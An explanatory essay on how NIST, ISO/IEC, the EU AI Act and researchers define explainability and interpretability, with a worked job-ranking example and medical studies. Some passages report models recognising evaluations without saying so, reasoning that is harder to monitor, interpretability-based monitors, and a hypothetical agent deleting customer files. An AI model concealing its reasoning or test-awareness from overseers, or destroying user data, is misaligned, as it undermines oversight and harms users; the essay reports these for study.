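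The purpose of the research can also bring it closer to NIST's interpretability. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team long focused on fully understanding a model's mechanisms, but now prioritizes work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Part of Anthropic's work is investigating unwanted behavior, which, Lindsey writes, often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's files. Evidence about the model's mechanisms can change what the deletion means to the person in charge. Evidence that the model internally represented the files as test data would point to a mistake, while evidence that it represented them as the customer's would point to something worse.

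### Standards, laws and policy

Official texts also differ on what the words mean. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published their AI vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2022. It defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. A note links explainability to the question "why?", which NIST associates with interpretability. The standard does not define interpretability. NIST wrote its own definition of explainability in January 2023, though it could have quoted this one.

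An earlier ISO/IEC report on testing AI systems, TR 29119-11, defines explainability as the level of understanding of how a system came up with a given result, and interpretability as the level of understanding of how the underlying technology works. NIST would put both under explainability. A newer specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254, covers the two together and names them separately in its title.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to NIST's sense of interpretability, although it treats the matter as one of transparency. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the explanation need not cover the model's workings.

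US credit rules fall in between. Broniatowski notes that Regulation B requires lenders to give the "principal reasons" for refusing credit and to describe accurately the factors they actually considered or scored. So the reasons must match the mechanism behind the decision while being written for an ordinary applicant.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 uses "interpretability" as mechanistic researchers do. It says that people poorly understand the inner workings of the most advanced systems, and that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output. It recommends a research program on interpretability, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The plan also calls for NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, which calls the same problem "explainability".

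| Source | "Explainable" | "Interpretable" | What is being understood | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, AI RMF | There is a representation of the system's mechanisms | The output has meaning in light of the system's purpose | The mechanism; the output | Operators, overseers and users |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Not separately defined | Can be explained or presented in understandable terms | The model or one decision | People in general |
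| Rudin | A second model accounts for a black box | The model's own form is restricted | The model's calculation | Decision-makers and troubleshooters |
| Sharkey and colleagues | Not separately defined | Researchers can describe the mechanisms | The inside of a neural network | Researchers and engineers |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | The system expresses the main factors behind a result | Not defined | The result | People in general |
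| ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 | How the system reached a result | How the technology works | One result; the technology | Not specified |
| EU AI Act | Affected people can learn the system's role in a decision | Deployers can make sense of the output and use it properly | The decision; the output | Affected people; deployers |
| US AI Action Plan | Technologists can say why a model gave an output | The inner workings are understood | Frontier models | Technologists |

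### Is NIST's usage worth the confusion?

The distinction is useful. Broniatowski describes a model that predicted the risk to pneumonia patients and whose form let experts see the effect of each input. They found that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk. Doctors could account for this: hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Rudin would call the model interpretable, and its form let experts find a dangerous error. But Broniatowski argues that seeing how such a model works may not help a doctor decide how to treat a particular patient. An organisation with only one word for both needs could easily show how a model works and forget to help doctors use its output.

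NIST's choice of labels is harder to defend. Congress asked NIST for common definitions, but NIST used "interpretability" for a different property from the one many researchers mean by it. Calling the two properties "mechanism" and "meaning" would have kept the distinction without conflicting with researchers' usage. Even people who write about AI governance reverse NIST's terms. *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance* uses explainability for human-friendly reasons and interpretability for what happens inside the model. Credo AI, which sells governance software, does the same in a glossary entry that lists NIST's framework among the rules explainability helps to satisfy.

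The clash also affects how critics read NIST. The essay *AI Interpretability, Explainability and the mechanistic reality that Compliance Frameworks miss* praises the framework but objects that its treatment of the two words downplays how opaque the most advanced models are. NIST says an organisation can often address interpretability risk by describing why a system made a recommendation. That claim looks naive if interpretability means understanding a neural network's internals, but much more modest if it means telling a loan officer what a score is for. The objection still applies to NIST's advice on explainability, since an organisation cannot describe a mechanism that nobody understands.

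A bank could make a more serious mistake. Suppose its compliance officer reads in Credo AI's glossary that interpretability is about a model's internal mechanics, and that explainability works even when a model is too complex to be fully interpreted. Because the bank uses a large neural network, the officer marks interpretability as unachievable. Under the framework, though, interpretability concerns what a score of 580 means for a loan, which the bank could have explained in a page of guidance without knowing anything about the network's internals.

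## What must an organisation do, and can it be done for a language model?

NIST does not require an organisation to do anything about explainability or interpretability, because the framework and its two accompanying guides, the Playbook and the Generative AI Profile, are voluntary. The framework covers both properties in a task called MEASURE 2.9.

### What NIST suggests

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) groups its tasks under four functions: GOVERN, MAP, MEASURE and MANAGE. In MAP, an organisation works out what a system is for and where people will use it. In MEASURE, it evaluates the system. Under MEASURE 2.9, the model should be "explained, validated, and documented", and the organisation should interpret the output in the context it described under MAP.

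NIST sets no pass mark for either half. The Playbook instead suggests that organisations record what level of explainability or interpretability the system's purpose requires. NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook page for this function, lists suggested actions for MEASURE 2.9. They include:

- using inherently explainable models, such as decision trees and linear models, where possible
- keeping audit logs
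- trying out explanations before deployment on users and on people the system may affect
- testing explanations for fidelity, which is how closely they match the model
- checking whether the model changes over time.

NIST warns on the same page that explanations "may not accurately summarize complex systems". The fidelity test therefore fills a gap in section 3.5, but NIST does not say how to run it or what result is good enough. The page also lists "interpretability" as a property of an explanation, while in section 3.5 it is a property of the system's output.

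None of the inherently explainable models that NIST lists is a language model. For language models, an organisation can use NIST's Generative AI Profile of July 2024, which lists two suggested actions under MEASURE 2.9. The first is to apply explanation methods and document the results. These methods include counterfactual prompts (changing the prompt and comparing the outputs), occlusion (removing part of the input) and surrogate models (simpler models that imitate the original). The second is to document the model, including its architecture, training data, fine-tuning, proposed use and limitations.

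Both actions are mainly about the model. A record of the proposed use would help someone interpret an output, but neither action involves telling users what an output means for them. Elsewhere in the Profile, NIST suggests testing instructions with users and using visualizations to help non-technical people understand how a system works.

More detailed advice on documentation may follow. NIST has published an initial draft on documenting datasets and models and plans to submit the finished text to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work.

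Banks must also satisfy examiners. In November 2026 the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued "Super Intelligence", a framework for examining how banks use AI, mainly generative models and AI agents. None of its sixteen components has explainability or interpretability in its title. The closest titles are "Testing", "Documentation & Auditability" and "Reporting & Transparency".

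The first component overlaps with NIST's interpretability, because the OCC writes that effective risk management begins with a clearly defined and documented purpose. A bank can't tell a loan officer what a score means until it has decided what the score is for. The OCC also judges risk by the consequences of failure rather than by technical sophistication, so a system that is easy to explain may still need strict controls. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

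### Example: ranking job applications

NIST says an organisation could write its own version of the framework for a particular use, such as hiring. Suppose a company receives 200 applications for a job running a warehouse. A language model compares each application with the job description and gives it a score from 0 to 100. Software ranks the applications by score, and a recruiter reads the top 20. One applicant, who ran a warehouse for six years but has not worked for the past two, comes 64th.

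**What happened?** The company needs a log of the model's version and instructions, the application text it received, the score, the rank, and what the recruiter did next. If the software that converted the application to text had dropped a page, the log would show the missing text. The Playbook also suggests keeping statistics on how often people override the system.

To explain how the model reached a score, the company can use counterfactual prompts, changing part of the prompt to see whether the score changes. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) adapts this technique to find what in a prompt causes an output to have a particular characteristic. It argues that the traditional version cannot be applied directly to generative systems. A language model can score the same application differently each time, so a single changed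 score is weak evidence that the change in the prompt caused it.

The company could choose "reaches the top 20" as the characteristic and run each version of the application 50 times, keeping the other applicants' scores fixed. The results here are invented:

| Version of the application | Runs in which it reached the top 20 |
|---|---|
| Original | 4 of 50 |
| Same facts in different words | 5 of 50 |
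| Dates moved so that the warehouse job ended this month | 31 of 50 |
| Two years of unrelated office work added after the warehouse job | 29 of 50 |

Rewording makes almost no difference, so the model is not just reacting to any edit. Adding office work raises the success rate by 50 percentage points (95% confidence interval 34 to 66), although it adds no warehouse experience. The employment gap itself seems to be reducing the applicant's chances.

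**Why did the applicant rank 64th, and what does it mean?** The recruiter and the applicant need different statements. The company could tell the recruiter: "The rank is the model's estimate of how well an application fits the job description, not a prediction of how well someone will do the job. The model gives lower ranks to applications with employment gaps, so read those yourself." It could tell the applicant: "We did not read your application because our software ranked it too low, mainly because you have not worked for two years. You can ask for a person to review it."

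Without the experiment, the company might have wrongly written that other candidates had more relevant experience. The accurate letter raises a harder problem, because a two-year gap may have little to do with whether someone can run a warehouse. The company should probably fix the ranking before it works on the letter.

The company could also follow NIST's advice to use an inherently explainable model for the ranking. The language model would only extract facts, such as years spent managing a warehouse, and a short formula would turn them into a score. The recruiter could check each fact against the application. The company might miss good candidates with unusual careers, but it would know exactly how the formula had scored them.

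### What can researchers see inside a large model?

The experiment shows which changes to the application affect the score, but not what happens inside the model. Researchers have better tools for studying this than they did when NIST published the framework, but they still cannot fully explain how a large model works. Lindsey, writing in December 2026, reports more progress in translating a model's internal activity into text than in producing a full explanation. Anthropic uses monitors based on these translation tools in production, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

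One of these tools is the natural language autoencoder, introduced in May in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the output of earlier tools, such as the graphs behind the Dallas example, is hard to read. In the new method, one part turns an activation into a plain English description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description (The Decoder, *AI safety tests have a new problem*).

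If the reconstruction is close to the original, the description has kept much of the information. But it could still include a false detail that barely affects the reconstruction. Suppose the tool produced "long employment gap, risky hire" for the warehouse applicant. The company would have a good lead, but to confirm it, someone would need to alter that part of the model's activity and see whether the score changed.

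Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its processing. A Jacobian records how much a small change to each number in one set would change each number in another. The original lens averages Jacobians over many positions in the text, some of which add a lot of noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts. In their tests, this version revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. It still produces some spurious words, which they filter out afterwards, and they present the work as preliminary.

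For the warehouse job, such a lens might show that the model had represented the idea of an employment gap, but it would not show how much the gap lowered the score. The company might also be unable to use the lens, which requires access to the model's internal numbers. Vendors of commercial models do not normally give customers that access.

An organisation can therefore offer useful evidence about "how" for a language model, but cannot fully describe the mechanism. NIST allows for this in MEASURE 1.1, under which organisations should document any trustworthiness characteristics they will not or cannot measure. The hiring company could record that it has tested the effect of changes to applications but does not know how the model combines the information internally.

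### Can the model give its own reasons?

An easier option is to have the model write a reason next to each score. A recruiter would probably take this as the explanation for the score, but "I gave a low score because of limited experience" is a claim about cause, and it is faithful only if limited experience did lower the score.

The company can check this with the same experiment. The original application missed the top 20 in 46 of the 50 runs. If the model's written reason mentioned the employment gap in only five of those, it would have left out an important cause in the other 41. If the model writes the score before the reason, the reason cannot have contributed to the score.

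Evidence from natural language autoencoders suggests that models can leave important things out of what they write. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* describes Anthropic's results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems used to test models. The autoencoders' readouts indicated that Claude had recognized the problem as a test in 26% of cases. The figure was under 1% for real conversations that users had agreed to share. Claude's written output revealed this recognition far less often.

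The large gap between tests and real conversations makes it less likely that the readouts are just noise. But these figures measure what Claude left unsaid, not whether recognizing a test changed its answers. So they are weaker evidence of unfaithful reasons than an experiment that changes one input and checks whether the model mentions it.

Written reasoning may be less informative in newer models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model may not need written reasoning to score a job application, so an employer should not treat the model's stated reason as a record of how it reached the score.

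### Do explanations improve decisions?

An explanation could still help someone make a better decision even if it isn't faithful to how the model produced its output. A recruiter who reads "no forklift certificate" can look for the certificate, whether or not it affected the score. Two medical studies from 2026 tested whether explanations from language models help in practice.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues recruited 101 US radiologists for *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, an old model by 2026 standards. The advice was a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis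 with a step-by-step explanation.

| Comparison | Difference in radiologists' accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation, against no AI | +5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| List of five diagnoses, against no AI | +2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Step-by-step explanation, against no AI | +12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |
| Step-by-step explanation, against diagnosis with little or no explanation | +7.2 | 0.3 to 14.2 |

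The step-by-step explanations came with better advice, though. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it explained itself step by step and 75% when it gave the standard answer. That difference of one case in 20 could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points if the radiologists always followed the advice. The advantage over the standard answer was also no longer significant at the usual 5% level once the researchers adjusted for differences between the radiologists. The results are encouraging, but they do not show how much of the improvement came from the explanations.

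These explanations linked the diagnosis to the patient's symptoms and scans, which a radiologist can check. They did not describe how GPT-4 worked, so they also weren't explanations in NIST's sense. Spitzer and colleagues measured whether the radiologists reached the right diagnosis, which they could do even if an explanation wasn't faithful to how GPT-4 reached its answer.

The *Nature Medicine* study of skin diagnoses described earlier shows what can happen when people cannot check an explanation. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that the researchers showed laypeople and primary care physicians images of skin conditions, along with either an AI diagnosis, a diagnosis and a language model's written explanation, or example images of similar conditions.

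When the AI was right, the written explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by 13.4%, more than the other kinds of help did. When the AI was wrong, laypeople's accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and by 14.6% with the diagnosis alone. If these figures are percentage points, the AI would have to be right more than about 61% of the time for advice with an explanation to raise their accuracy overall. The explanations also often made laypeople more confident, whether or not the AI was right.

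AI advice improved the physicians' accuracy by 17.7% with an explanation and 25.8% without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the explanations made the physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

NIST writes in section 3.5 that explainability and interpretability together help people "gain deeper insights into the functionality and trustworthiness" of a system. Someone with that insight should be better at noticing when the system is wrong. The physicians' confidence fits that expectation, but the laypeople became easier to mislead. *Four Principles* requires explanations to be accurate, so NIST could reply that a persuasive argument for a wrong diagnosis is a bad explanation. But the laypeople could not tell which explanations were bad, so the organisation has to check accuracy for them.

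This is a problem for the Playbook's suggestion that organisations ask users whether explanations are accurate, clear and understandable. Users can judge whether an explanation is clear, but they may be wrong about whether it is accurate. The hiring company would learn more by giving recruiters some rankings it knows are wrong, with and without the model's reasons, and counting how many errors they catch. Rejected applicants could not do the same check, because they see only their own application.
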